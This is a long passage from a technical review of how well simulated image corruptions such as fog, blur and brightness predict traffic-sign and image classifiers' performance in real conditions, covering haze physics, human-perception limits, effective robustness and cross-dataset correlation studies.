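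The law in this form also assumes uniform fog. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017), which added fog to street scenes, calls this a strong assumption but considers the resulting images good proxies for real fog if the distances are accurate. For a single small sign the assumption seems fairly mild, since only the fog between the sign and the camera matters.

The fog's colour should match the background light, and real fog is usually greyer than *DeepCert*'s. Mohamed and Huang measured the colour of real fog in over 2,000 daytime photographs from two collections. On a scale where pure white is 1, the red, green and blue values were nearly equal, at about 0.64 in one collection and 0.85 to 0.88 in the other. The haze formula multiplies the difference between a digit and its background by 1 − ε whatever the fog's colour. But the colour does affect the overall brightness,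 and a network may be sensitive to that.

The most damaging assumption is that pixel values are proportional to light. Koschmieder's law adds amounts of light, but the values in ordinary image files have been gamma-corrected. Gamma correction is a curve that cameras apply to reserve more of the available brightness steps for dark tones. The light is roughly proportional to the stored value raised to the power 2.2.

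Real fog would wash out a sign faster than the haze formula does, because the formula mixes stored pixel values without first converting them to light. Suppose a digit has a stored value of 0.1, its background has 0.9, and white fog blocks half the light. The formula gives 0.55 for the digit and 0.95 for the background, a difference of 0.40. Converting the values to light, mixing, and converting back gives 0.73 and 0.95, a difference of 0.22. With fog at a stored value of 0.64, this second method gives a difference of 0.31, still below the formula's 0.40.

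This changes the distances a lot. For the same digit and background in white fog, the contrast that the formula leaves at a level of 0.225 matches real fog at about 2 m, not 8.5 m, and the contrast at 0.451 matches about 7 m, not 20 m. The order of the two networks stays the same, but the original figures are not a sound basis for deciding how early a car can read a sign.

Estimating fog density from a photograph is even harder. *From Fog Chamber to Aircraft Window* (2026) pairs clear and foggy images from a small chamber but doesn't estimate β from them, because the team had not calibrated the camera's response, its exposure or the brightness of the fog.

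### Where simple formulas and cameras differ

Uniform haze is more realistic on a flat sign than on the scene around it. The margin of a GTSRB crop often shows trees or sky well behind the sign, which real fog would hide more. CIFAR-10 photographs have no recorded distances, so adding realistic fog to them would require estimating the depth of every pixel. The depth model that Mohamed and Huang chose was within 25 percent of the true distance for 81 percent of pixels on a driving dataset. At 100 m visibility, mistaking 20 m for 25 m raises the haze level from 0.45 to 0.53. Another model was more accurate at close range but estimated that the sky was 40 to 50 m away, which would leave clear sky behind a foggy street.

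The haze formula also treats the camera's settings as fixed. Fog can brighten a scene, and a camera with automatic exposure may then let in less light, which makes the recorded fog greyer.

The haze formula starts from a finished photograph and shrinks its noise along with everything else, whereas a real sensor adds noise after the light has passed through the fog. Simulated haze may therefore be too easy at high levels. *SynFog* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2024) shows that restoring the contrast of a real foggy photograph leaves worse noise where the fog is denser. At a haze level of 0.99, a digit with brightness 0.1 on a background of 0.9 differs from it by 0.008, or about two of the 255 brightness steps. A network that receives exact numbers might use that difference, but in a real camera the noise could easily hide it.

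At night, street lamps and headlights light up fog unevenly, so the law's assumption of a single background light no longer holds. Xie and colleagues tested this in a dark glass chamber 1.5 m long, with light bars along its front and a laser to measure the fog. They photographed a chart of 24 colours as the fog cleared and compared the photographs with simulations from the simple law and from a detailed model that traced scattered light. The detailed model followed the changes in colour, but the law did not. The law handles this kind of lighting worst, so the result doesn't show a similar error in daylight.

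Conditions also occur together. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023) tries to reflect this on GTSRB by assigning a realistic driving situation to each of the 1,307 series of training images. Each series shows one sign as the car approaches, and the situation determines which of nine defects appear, including rain, darkness, haze, dirt on the sign and a steamed-up lens. Most defects stay the same throughout the approach, while motion blur and glare from artificial light can change from frame to frame. This is closer to real driving than applying one defect to every image, but it makes the cause of any single error harder to find.

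A lens blurs the light before the software crops the sign and resizes it to 32×32 pixels, but *DeepCert* adds blur after resizing. Berghoff and colleagues give image sizes from about 25 to 266 pixels. A blur with a standard deviation of 3 pixels in the camera becomes 0.36 pixels when a 266-pixel crop is shrunk to 32, and 3.8 pixels when a 25-pixel crop is enlarged to 32. The same lens blur would therefore hardly affect a near sign but could make a distant one unreadable. A test that adds equal blur to every 32×32 image blurs near signs too much or distant signs too little.

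### When nobody could read the sign

Strong perturbations can destroy the information that the label depends on. The network's answer is then a guess, and an engineer learns little from a wrong one except that the network didn't abstain.

Temel, Alshawi and colleagues (2019) set the five levels of a related video dataset by eye in *Challenging Environments for Traffic Sign Detection*. Level 1 leaves the signs as visible to a person as before, and level 5 makes small and distant ones nearly impossible to see. They tested the four best programs from a competition to find signs in the videos. Recall, the share of signs found, fell by 0.28 on average under severe conditions. Some of that loss probably comes from signs that a person would have missed too, because every labelled sign still counts at level 5.

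In crowd counting, where a program estimates how many people are in a picture, researchers can correct the label after altering the picture. *CrowdCC* (Hasan and Peng, 2026) subtracts people from the correct count when an alteration crops them out or covers them. The seven alterations that do this remove a median of 9.4 percent of the heads, and up to 80.3 percent in one case. Scoring a program against the original count would penalize it for missing people who are no longer visible.

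A sign classifier has only one label per image, so a tester has to leave out unreadable images or accept "unreadable" as the correct answer. A single cut-off, such as a haze level of 0.8, wouldn't work well for either approach, because an overexposed sign may be unreadable at 0.3 while a crisp black-and-white one may still be readable at 0.9.

### Letting people set the limit

In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) propose a rule for how strong a test should be: if a change to an image doesn't affect a person's decision, it shouldn't affect the network's. To apply the rule, they needed a common scale for different kinds of change and data on how strong a change must be before people start to fail.

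The scale is called visual change, Δv. It uses visual information fidelity (VIF), a formula that estimates how much of the original picture's visible information survives in the altered one. A VIF of 1 means that nothing is lost, and

Δv = 1 − VIF.

Δv is 0 if people can't see the change or if it improves the picture. Its advantage over ε is that it depends on the image. Extra brightness may hide the object in a bright photograph but reveal it in a dark one, so Δv differs between the two.

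The team began with 50 image transformations from two software libraries. A checklist of computer vision hazards linked 45 of these to safety, and 31 could vary continuously. They chose eight with different entries on the checklist, none of them haze: changes to the red, green and blue levels, contrast, defocus blur, brightness, frost, random colour shifts, JPEG compression and Gaussian noise.

About 2,000 people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, and the participant then chose "car" or "not car". Nobody saw more than one version of the same picture. For each transformation, the team used 1,000 pairs of original and altered ImageNet photographs and collected five answers per picture, for a total of 80,000 across all transformations. They ran a second experiment on CIFAR-10 with four of the transformations.

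They then sorted the pairs by Δv and looked for the point where people's performance dropped by a statistically significant amount. This gave two limits, one for each kind of requirement:

- **Correctness-preservation.** For all changes up to the limit t_c, the network's accuracy must be at least as high as on the original images.
- **Prediction-preservation.** For all changes up to the limit t_p, the network must keep its original label at least as often as it does for barely altered images. This needs no correct labels, so a tester can use it on unlabelled photographs.

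On CIFAR-10 the limits were:

| Limit | JPEG compression | Frost | Contrast | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t_c | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| t_p | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.89 |

In several cases, people tolerated stronger perturbations on the larger ImageNet photographs, where t_c was 0.94 for JPEG compression and 0.98 for defocus blur. Hu and colleagues say that limits from one kind of image can't be reused for another. They found similar curves using only 60 percent of their ImageNet pictures, but this is a fairly weak check because they compared each subset with the full data that contained it.

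None of the 13 networks tested met any requirement with 95 percent confidence. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on images perturbed within the human limits was 0.8 to 8.0 percentage points lower than on the original images. On ImageNet, the loss was about half a point or less, and a few networks kept their labels slightly more often than required, but the margin was too small to reach 95 percent confidence.

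The pass mark is strict, because a network passes only if its estimated loss in accuracy plus 1.645 standard deviations is zero or less. For ResNet-50 and Gaussian noise, the estimated loss was 0.45 points, with a standard deviation of 0.61. With that much uncertainty, the network would need to score a full point higher on noisy images than on clean ones to pass, and its clean accuracy was already 99.5 percent. The limit is more lenient toward people, because it ignores any drop in their performance that is too small to be significant. The ImageNet failures are therefore weak evidence that people do better. A loss of 8 points on CIFAR-10 is much harder to explain by these uneven standards.

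The requirements also compare each network with itself, not with people, so a network that falls from 99.6 to 98.7 percent accuracy misses the target even if people are less accurate on the same pictures throughout.

The limits are perhaps more useful for checking existing test suites. CIFAR-10-C includes brightness and frost changes beyond the point where people begin to fail, but its contrast and JPEG compression changes stop short of that point. This can alter rankings. A network called RLAT came first of seven on CIFAR-10-C's JPEG images, with 99.1 percent accuracy. Over the full range of JPEG compression that people tolerate, it scored 94.4 percent and ranked fifth by loss from clean accuracy.

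In a follow-up to this work, Shen and colleagues collected human data for 14 corruptions at strengths up to the loss of all visible information. They conclude that the gap between people and networks is larger than earlier tests had suggested. They also found that some corruptions affect people in similar ways, so a new task could need fewer experiments.

A traffic-sign version would still need new participants. Telling 30 from 80 takes finer detail than spotting a car, so the limits would probably be lower. Drivers have more than 200 milliseconds to look, though, which would raise the limits. Hu and colleagues chose the short viewing time to make the comparison with networks fairer, but a safety requirement might reasonably cover whatever an attentive driver can read.

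### Matching severity to photographs

The limits of human recognition indicate how strong a perturbation can be before the test becomes unfair, but not whether such conditions occur or whether the simulation looks like them. To check this, some researchers compare their simulated images with real ones.

Hasan and Peng use real photographs to set limits on the simulated rain and snow in *CrowdCC*, which has 23 corruptions at three severities. They compared photographs labelled as rainy or snowy with clear ones and chose two measurements that distinguished each kind of weather from clear conditions. They used contrast and colour saturation for rain, and brightness and saturation for snow. At every severity, the simulated weather has to fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the real photographs on these measurements.

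This check rules out rain that is far greyer or flatter than any in the photographs. It can't show that the drops look right, because fading a clear picture would also lower its contrast and saturation. The upper limit also excludes the most extreme tenth of real weather on each measurement, which may include the cases that matter most for safety. The check covers only rain and snow. Haze increased counting errors more than all but two of the other corruptions, but it wasn't compared with real photographs in this way.

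Hasan and Peng call the benchmark "a controlled stress test" and warn that its ranking of models may not hold for real weather. Simulation may introduce flaws that affect some models more than others, and they didn't test combinations such as low light with motion blur.

People can judge realism directly, but their judgement may not match what a network responds to. In 440 comparisons, participants preferred Mohamed and Huang's fog to that of an established method 93 percent of the time, though this doesn't show that anyone would mistake it for real fog. When the team trained object detectors on this fog and then on real foggy photographs at the usual learning rate, the detectors did worse in real fog than detectors trained only on the real photographs. A learning rate ten times higher turned the disadvantage into a small gain, but the team ran this experiment with only one random seed.

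### Whether a useful test has to look real

A perturbation can be useful without looking real. A doctor's eye chart doesn't look like a street, but it still identifies people who shouldn't drive without glasses. Similarly, uniform white haze tests whether a network can read a sign with low contrast. If the network fails at a haze level where anyone can read the number, it has a weakness that needs attention, whether the low contrast comes from fog, a faded sign or a dirty windscreen.

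The cause of a failure is also easier to identify with simple formulas than with the more lifelike haze in CURE-TSR, and simple formulas keep formal proofs feasible.

Passing a simulated test is weaker evidence about a network than failing one. A network that classifies signs correctly in noiseless haze may fail once a real sensor adds noise, and one that tolerates blur on a 32×32 image may fail on a distant sign seen through a dirty lens. Failures can also mislead if they come from something that only the simulation produces, such as a hard edge where an estimated distance is wrong.

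How much realism matters seems to vary. Xie and colleagues trained a fog-removal network twice on the same scenes, once with fog from their detailed simulation and once with fog from the simple law. They used each version to remove fog from two collections of real photographs, then ran an object detector on the results. On one collection, the detector's average precision was 69.7 percent after training with the detailed fog and 59.7 percent after training with the simple fog. On the other collection, it was 55.3 percent with both versions.

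When the goal is to find faults to repair, it matters more that a person can still read the sign than that the haze looks convincing. A claim about visibility in metres needs at least the right fog colour, correct handling of the stored pixel values and a known distance to the sign. Choosing between two networks requires evidence that the one that does better in simulated haze also does better in real haze, and neither physics nor human judgement can supply that evidence.

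## Comparisons with performance on natural images

Researchers can test whether a network that does better in simulated haze also does better in real haze by running many models on both altered images and ordinary photographs and checking whether the same models do best on both. A synthetic shift is a difference between training and test images that comes from altering existing images, as *DeepCert* and CIFAR-10-C do. A natural shift comes from photographing or collecting the test images differently, for example in another country or in worse weather.

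Published comparisons of classifier performance on simulated conditions and on natural images range from almost no agreement to a close match. Much of the difference between studies comes from how they measure robustness.

### Separating robustness from accuracy

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two models. Model A labels 80 percent of the standard test images correctly and 75 percent of the shifted ones, a drop of 5 points. Model B scores 90 percent and 76 percent, a drop of 14 points. Taori and colleagues would call A more robust, because B's one-point lead on the shifted images is smaller than its ten-point lead on the standard images would suggest.

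How much less depends on what ordinary models do. Suppose that ordinary models with 80 percent on the standard test usually score 70 percent on the shifted one, and that those with 90 percent usually score 80 percent. A is then 5 points above expectation and B is 4 points below it. This difference from expectation is effective robustness:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

Here acc₁ and acc₂ are model f's accuracies on the standard and shifted images, and β gives the accuracy expected on the shifted images for a given accuracy on the standard ones. To find β, Taori and colleagues convert each accuracy a to ln(a/(1 − a)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 100 percent. They then fit a straight line to the converted accuracies of models that had no special robustness training.

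A model can have high effective robustness and still be a poor choice. Taori and colleagues tested models on short runs of video, counting a model as wrong if it mislabelled any of up to 20 similar frames around a chosen one. On one video collection, networks trained on adversarial examples scored 6.7 points higher than their accuracy on single frames predicted. But among networks with the ResNet-50 design, this training lowered accuracy on the same test by an average of 8.5 points. It had also reduced their single-frame accuracy so much that the predicted score fell. They therefore also report relative robustness, which is the change in shifted accuracy that a training method causes, and look for methods that improve both measures.

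### Weak transfer among 204 ImageNet models

The study tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. The models included 78 with standard training, 86 designed or trained for robustness, and 30 trained on much more data than the usual ImageNet set. The synthetic conditions included 38 versions of the common corruptions at five severities, adversarial attacks, and images repainted in other styles.

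For natural shifts, the team used unaltered images. ImageNetV2 is a new test set whose makers repeated the steps used to build the original. ObjectNet shows household objects at odd angles and against unusual backgrounds. Two other collections consist of video frames. Standard accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly for ordinary models (r² = 1.00), so departures from this trend are easy to see.

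Taori and colleagues then tested whether models that handle corruptions well also have high effective robustness on natural images. They excluded models with standard training because those define the trend against which effective robustness is measured. Average accuracy over all the corruptions had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 and about zero on ObjectNet. The correlations were higher for the video frames, at 0.61 and 0.52, so the study's main finding of weak transfer doesn't apply equally to every natural shift.

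The correlations also vary a lot between corruptions. These compare effective robustness on the published ImageNet-C files, or their equivalents, with effective robustness on three kinds of natural image:

| Simulated change | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | Single video frames | Worst of neighbouring frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.26 |
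| Defocus blur | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| Snow | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Fog | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.04 | −0.64 |
| Contrast | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.17 | −0.61 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.71 |

Performance under brightness changes and blur is among the better predictors of performance on new collections of photographs, while performance under noise predicts almost nothing. No corruption is a good predictor in every column.

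The negative figures for fog and contrast probably come from the adversarially trained networks, which do unusually well on neighbouring frames but, as Taori and colleagues note, get worse on contrast changes. The fog scores on RobustBench are consistent with this, since adversarially trained networks did far worse there than a standard one.

Some of the higher correlations may be partly due to file handling. When the team applied the changes in memory with its own code instead of using the published compressed files, the correlation fell from 0.56 to 0.34 for brightness on ImageNetV2 and from 0.40 to −0.07 for Gaussian blur on ObjectNet.

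### Training on corruptions and training on more data

Accuracy under a corruption can predict accuracy on natural images even when training on that corruption doesn't help. Taori and colleagues trained copies of ResNet-50, each on a single corruption. On ImageNetV2, the copy trained on brightness changes scored 0.3 points below expectation, about the same as the copy trained without them (0.4 below). Training on simulated fog lowered clean accuracy from 76.1 to 71.8 percent and average accuracy over all the corruptions from 42.1 to 37.9 percent. The fog-trained copy scored 0.8 points below expectation on ImageNetV2.

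General augmentation helped much more on corrupted images than on new photographs. An ordinary ResNet-50 averaged 41.6 percent on the corruptions and had an effective robustness of −0.8 points on ImageNetV2. Training with AugMix raised these figures to 50.8 percent and −0.5 points, and adding DeepAugment, another augmentation method, raised them to 58.3 percent and −0.1 points.

One exception was ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects, on which combining AugMix and DeepAugment gave 11.2 points of effective robustness. Whether training on synthetically altered images helps depends on how the natural images differ from the training images.

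More training data helped more consistently, but not by much and not in every case. Networks trained on a billion Instagram images scored about 1.5 points higher on ImageNetV2 than the trend predicted, while a network trained on 300 million images from a Google collection scored 0.2 points lower than predicted. The most accurate model in the study lost 7.5 points between the standard test and ImageNetV2, compared with a predicted loss of 8.6. People score about the same on both sets, so the new images are not simply harder to recognise.

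None of these natural image collections focuses on bad weather. ImageNetV2 differs from the original test set in subtle ways that its makers did not intend, and there is little reason to expect training on fog to improve performance on it. The study is good evidence against treating a corruption score as a general measure of robustness, but much weaker evidence about whether simulated fog predicts performance in real fog.

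### Choosing corruptions that predict better

Averaging over whatever corruptions a suite includes may be part of the problem. In *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) looked for rules for choosing a better set. They started with 40 corruptions and measured how much each pair overlaps, meaning how much training on one protects a network against the other.

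In an invented example, a standard network keeps 60 percent of its clean accuracy under blur, a network trained on blur keeps 90 percent, and one trained on noise keeps 75 percent. Noise training therefore gives half as much protection against blur as blur training does (15 points out of 30). If blur training gives a quarter as much protection against noise as noise training does, the overlap score, which can't go below zero, is the average of the two fractions, 0.375.

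Laugros and colleagues used these scores to sort the corruptions into six categories. Five have a fairly clear meaning (changes of position or shape, blurs, lighting, fine-grained artefacts such as noise, and colour), and the sixth is a mixture. To check the categories, they tested 21 ImageNet models on every corruption. The models' accuracy losses on two corruptions had an average correlation of 0.67 if the corruptions were in the same category and 0.10 if they were in different ones.

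They then built 1,000 random suites for each of several recipes and compared the models' losses on each suite with their losses on five natural collections, including ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet. The average correlations were:

| Corruptions in the suite | Categories covered | Correlation with natural shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 0.668 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.694 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.716 |
| 12 | 4 | 0.720 |
| 12 | 6 | 0.740 |
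| 18 | 6 | 0.748 |

Covering more categories helps, as does including more corruptions from each and keeping the categories balanced. When the team swapped corruptions in the 12-item suites so that some categories had many more members than others, the correlation fell from 0.740 to as low as 0.680. ImageNet-C averaged 0.702, and ImageNet-P, its companion set of gradually changing images, averaged 0.650.

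The 18-item suites' gain over ImageNet-C is small, and it reverses on ImageNetV2, where they had a correlation of 0.785, compared with 0.857 for ImageNet-C and 0.920 for ImageNet-P. Laugros and colleagues could not explain the reversal. Much of the gain came from ImageNet-R and a collection of sketches, which are hardly more similar to hazy road signs than ImageNetV2 is.

The correlation of 0.857 on ImageNetV2 is also much higher than the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found. This is probably mainly because Laugros and colleagues measured the plain drop in accuracy, without comparing it with the drop expected for a model of that quality. They say that their models have comparable clean accuracy, but the set runs from ResNet-18 to a large network trained on Instagram images. In the results from Taori and colleagues, those two score 69.8 and 84.2 percent on clean images and lose 34.8 and 21.0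 points on the corruptions. If stronger models lose less under both kinds of shift, the losses will be correlated even if the corruption results reflect only the models' general quality.

### Street scenes in real snow, fog and darkness

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) makes a comparison much closer to driving. Its models perform semantic segmentation: they label every pixel in a picture as, for example, "road", "car" or "traffic sign". All were trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs taken in ordinary weather in Germany and neighbouring countries.

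To test each model on synthetic corruptions, the team applied the 15 standard ones to Cityscapes images at severity 3, because earlier work had found severity 1 too weak and severity 5 too strong. To test it on natural conditions, they used ACDC, a set of street photographs taken in fog, rain and snow and at night. They scored each model by mean intersection over union, which takes the number of pixels that both the model and the correct answer assign to a kind of object, divides it by the number that either assigns to it, and averages the result over all kinds of object.

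| Simulated condition | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 corruptions | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Snow gives the closest match, although simulated snow looks quite different from real snow to a person. Fog matches poorly, and the suite's simulated fog does not vary with distance. The brightness result is less surprising than it seems, because that corruption lightens images, whereas night darkens them. The result therefore reflects a poorly chosen pair more than simulated lighting in general.

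Simulated frost, which overlays a partly transparent picture of ice, predicted performance in real fog better than simulated fog did. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that simulated frost and real fog may affect a model in similar ways. This may be right, but they don't test it, and when a study can compare many pairs of simulated and real conditions, some will match well by chance.

These figures are imprecise because the paper lists only 26 combinations of model design and image-processing network for Cityscapes. If these were 26 independent models, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 0.72 to 0.94 for snow and from about −0.04 to 0.65 for fog. The difference between snow and fog is unlikely to be due to chance, but simulated fog could be anything from useless to moderately good. Many of the models are also closely related, such as six sizes of one design, so the true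 uncertainty is larger.

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable substitute for real ones when comparing models, and that researchers needn't photograph bad conditions. Their average result gives this some support, but their fog results are evidence against it.

### How both results can be true

Taori and colleagues found a correlation of 0.24 for average corruptions, and Agnihotri and colleagues found 0.759. These figures are compatible because the two groups asked different questions.

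The most obvious difference is in the natural images. ACDC contains the kinds of weather that several of the corruptions imitate, while ImageNetV2 is a second collection of ordinary photographs. Performance on simulated snow is more likely to predict performance in real snow than performance on new photographs of everyday objects and animals. The tasks also differ, because a segmentation model labels every pixel of a street scene, while an ImageNet classifier chooses one of 1,000 labels for an image.

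The treatment of clean accuracy may matter just as much. Agnihotri and colleagues compare raw scores. Three models from the other study illustrate what can happen when raw scores are compared:

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy on corruptions (%) | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 21.6 | −0.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 41.6 | −0.8 |
| ResNeXt-101, Instagram | 85.4 | 65.5 | 1.3 |

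Accuracy on both the corruptions and ImageNetV2 rises steeply with clean accuracy, and all three models are within about a point of the trend on ImageNetV2. Raw scores on the two tests would therefore be highly correlated. Once the effect of clean accuracy is removed, little variation remains on ImageNetV2 for the corruption scores to predict. ResNet-50 scores 20 points higher than AlexNet on the corruptions but has slightly lower effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

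Something similar probably happens in segmentation. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a benchmark covering 76 segmentation models, found that models with better clean scores tend to do better on corrupted images, although it calls the relationship "some correlation" in one place and strong in another. Part of the 0.759 correlation may therefore reflect general model quality. That can't be the whole explanation, because it should also have raised the correlation for fog. Perhaps the models' scores in severity 3 fog were too close together for their order to mean much.

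If clean Cityscapes scores predict ACDC scores as well as the corruption scores do, a team could rank models without running the corruption tests. Agnihotri and colleagues don't report the correlation between clean Cityscapes and ACDC scores.

Which measure to use depends on the decision. Raw accuracy in fog is the right measure for an engineer choosing between finished networks, because the engineer wants the one that works best in fog, whether it is especially robust or just better in general. A researcher claiming that a new training method makes networks robust needs effective robustness, because otherwise any method that raises clean accuracy will appear to succeed.

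### CIFAR-10.1

In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) tested classifiers on CIFAR-10.1, a new set of about 2,000 natural images. They drew the images from the larger collection that had supplied the original ones and followed the original selection procedure as closely as they could. A broad range of classifiers scored 4 to 10 percentage points lower on the new images than on the original test set. In a 2019 follow-up that covered more classifiers, the losses ranged from 3 to 15 points.

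The newest models lost less accuracy than older ones on the new images and remained the most accurate. This suggests that the drop did not come from researchers reusing the same test set for years and choosing models that happen to suit it, since the newest models would then have lost the most accuracy. Recht and colleagues concluded that the classifiers are sensitive to very small differences in how people select images.

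These losses on new, undamaged pictures can be about as large as those in corruption tests. The AugMix network on RobustBench, for example, loses 6.7 percentage points between clean CIFAR-10 images and the visibly damaged ones in CIFAR-10-C. So even a network's accuracy on clean images (ε = 0) may overstate how well it would do on new photographs of the same ten classes.

CIFAR-10.1 has 2,000 images, so an accuracy near 90 percent has a margin of error of about 1.3 points. That is small enough to confirm the losses in accuracy but too large to rank networks as close as the leaders on CIFAR-10-C. Like ImageNetV2, CIFAR-10.1 doesn't isolate weather or lighting, so it can't be used to check whether the fog in CIFAR-10-C resembles real fog.

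### Dark and bright photographs in GTSRB

GTSRB has no labels for haze, but the brightness of its photographs can be measured. *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, Hassani and Pappas, 2020) used brightness cut-offs to form a dark group and a bright group of photographs. This gave a natural shift within the dataset, because the differences in light were already in the photographs.

In a version of the experiment in his thesis, Robey used the ten largest classes, training classifiers on the dark photographs and testing them on the bright ones. The standard methods labelled only about half of the bright signs correctly. Model-based training, this time with a network that brightens dark images instead of adding snow, did 10 to 20 percent better.

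The brightening network learned from unlabelled examples of both groups, so the method suits developers who have photographs of the new condition but haven't labelled them. The experiment doesn't show how well a classifier would perform in lighting that nobody had photographed.

An accuracy of about 50 percent is far below the result in the case study by Berghoff and colleagues, whose networks kept the right label for more than 90 percent of signs under simple simulated changes in brightness. But those networks were trained on the full range of lighting in GTSRB, while Robey's were trained only on dark signs. The gap is better evidence of what was missing from the training data than of whether simulated brightness is realistic.

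The groups may differ in more than brightness. Most of the 30 frames of each physical sign probably fall into the same group, so the classifiers would have had to handle new signs and backgrounds as well as new light. Robey describes the dark photographs as taken at night, but Stallkamp and colleagues recorded the dataset in daytime. The signs are more likely to be dark because of shade, a bright sky behind them or underexposure.

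### Traffic signs from other countries

In *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested a different natural shift. They merged many public collections into TS-1M, a dataset of more than a million images of 454 types of sign. To see how well models transfer to German signs, they removed GTSRB and every other German image from the training data, trained 19 models on the rest, and tested them on GTSRB.

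The models, which had never seen German signs, labelled 90.1 to 95.0 percent of the GTSRB images correctly. The best network in the 2011 competition, which had trained on GTSRB, reached 99.46 percent, so each model made at least nine times as many mistakes. Some of these mistakes may be less serious than they seem, because the models chose from 454 sign types, which include many more near-matches than GTSRB's 43.

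The models' ranking varied by collection. CLIP, which learned from image-caption pairs before the team trained it on signs, was the most accurate on nine of the ten held-out collections. The exception was GTSRB, where CLIP scored 94.3 percent and an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 94.9 percent. On Polish signs, CLIP scored 97.2 percent and ResNet-50 scored 84.6 percent.

A good score on the main TS-1M test did not predict a good score on held-out GTSRB. The correlation across the 19 models, calculated from the published accuracies, is about −0.4, or about −0.6 without the two models that did worst on GTSRB. The remaining 17 models are all within about one point of one another on GTSRB, so small quirks of that dataset could determine their order. These experiments involve no synthetic shift, but they show that performance on one set of real photographs can poorly predict which model will do best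 on another. This limits what to expect from simulated images.

TS-1M also offers a rough natural counterpart to tests with blur and pixelation. Zhao and colleagues picked out the signs whose images were smaller than 30×30 pixels, as happens when a sign is far away. These are some of the results, as percentages labelled correctly:

| Model | All test images | Images under 30×30 pixels | Difference (points) |
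|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 95.3 | 93.1 | 2.2 |
| LLaVA | 94.1 | 89.3 | 4.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 94.0 | 90.6 | 3.5 |
| SimMIM | 94.0 | 90.0 | 4.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 92.6 | 87.7 | 4.9 |
| MAE | 91.6 | 83.3 | 8.3 |

ResNet-50's error rate is 7.4 percent on all images and 12.3 percent on the small ones. The gap between small and larger images must be wider than this, since the figure for all images includes the small ones. LLaVA, ResNeXt-50 and SimMIM have almost the same overall accuracy but differ by up to 1.3 points on small images, the kind of difference effective robustness is meant to measure.

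Zhao and colleagues enlarged the data by about 30 percent with altered copies before splitting it, so the test set also contains altered copies and isn't purely natural. Some of the copies were blurred, noisy or changed in brightness. Small images may also differ from large ones in their source collection or type of sign, so size may not explain the whole loss.

### Ranking models and predicting error rates

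A high correlation between models' results in simulated and real conditions can support the claim that the model that does best in simulation will probably also do best in real conditions. People sometimes also use it to claim that the model's error rate in simulation will be close to its error rate on the road, but the correlation doesn't show how close the two rates are.

Suppose three networks score 90, 80 and 70 percent in simulated fog and 60, 50 and 40 percent in real fog. The scores are perfectly correlated, so the best network in simulation is also the best in real fog. But it misreads 40 percent of signs in real fog, compared with 10 percent in simulation.

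ImageNetV2 is a real case in which the standard test ranks models correctly but overstates their accuracy. Ordinary models' accuracy on the standard test predicts their accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly, yet even the best model in the study by Taori and colleagues is 7.5 points less accurate on ImageNetV2.

For ranking, the correlations from street scenes can be turned into something easier to picture. If the scores follow a bell-shaped distribution, a correlation of r means that the better of two randomly chosen models in the simulation is also the better one in reality with probability

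1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

This gives 83 percent for snow, 77 percent for the average of all the corruptions, and 61 percent for fog, compared with 50 percent by chance. The chances are lower for two models with similar scores, which is usually what a team has once it has narrowed its choice to a few good candidates. *DeepCert*'s models 3A and 3B are such a pair, so 3B's better performance in dense simulated haze is only weak evidence that it will do better in real fog. That inference also assumes that results for segmentation apply to sign classification, and that results for the suite's patchy fog apply to *DeepCert*'s uniform haze.

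To estimate error rates, a team needs at least some real measurements. It could photograph signs in fog, test a range of networks on the photographs, and fit a line from simulated scores to real ones. The line would correct for the simulation being too easy or too hard, and the team could use it to estimate the real accuracy of a new network. The estimate improves as the correlation between simulated and real scores rises. At a correlation of 0.759, the typical error would be about 65 percent of the error from guessing the average for every network. At the 0.349 found for fog, it would be about 94 percent.

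## From benchmark scores to traffic-sign recognition in vehicles

A team could use a line fitted from simulated scores to real ones to estimate how often a network misreads cropped photographs of signs in fog. But a car works out the speed limit it shows drivers from many camera frames and often a digital map. Combining these sources can correct the classifier's mistakes or add new ones. A car whose network misreads 2 percent of GTSRB images could therefore show a wrong limit much more or much less than 2 percent of the time.

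### The steps around the classifier

A car's sign-recognition system has to find the sign in a full camera frame, track it from frame to frame, and read it. It also has to decide whether the sign applies to the car, check the reading against a map, and keep the result after the sign is out of view. GTSRB tests only the reading, because its images are already cropped around the signs.

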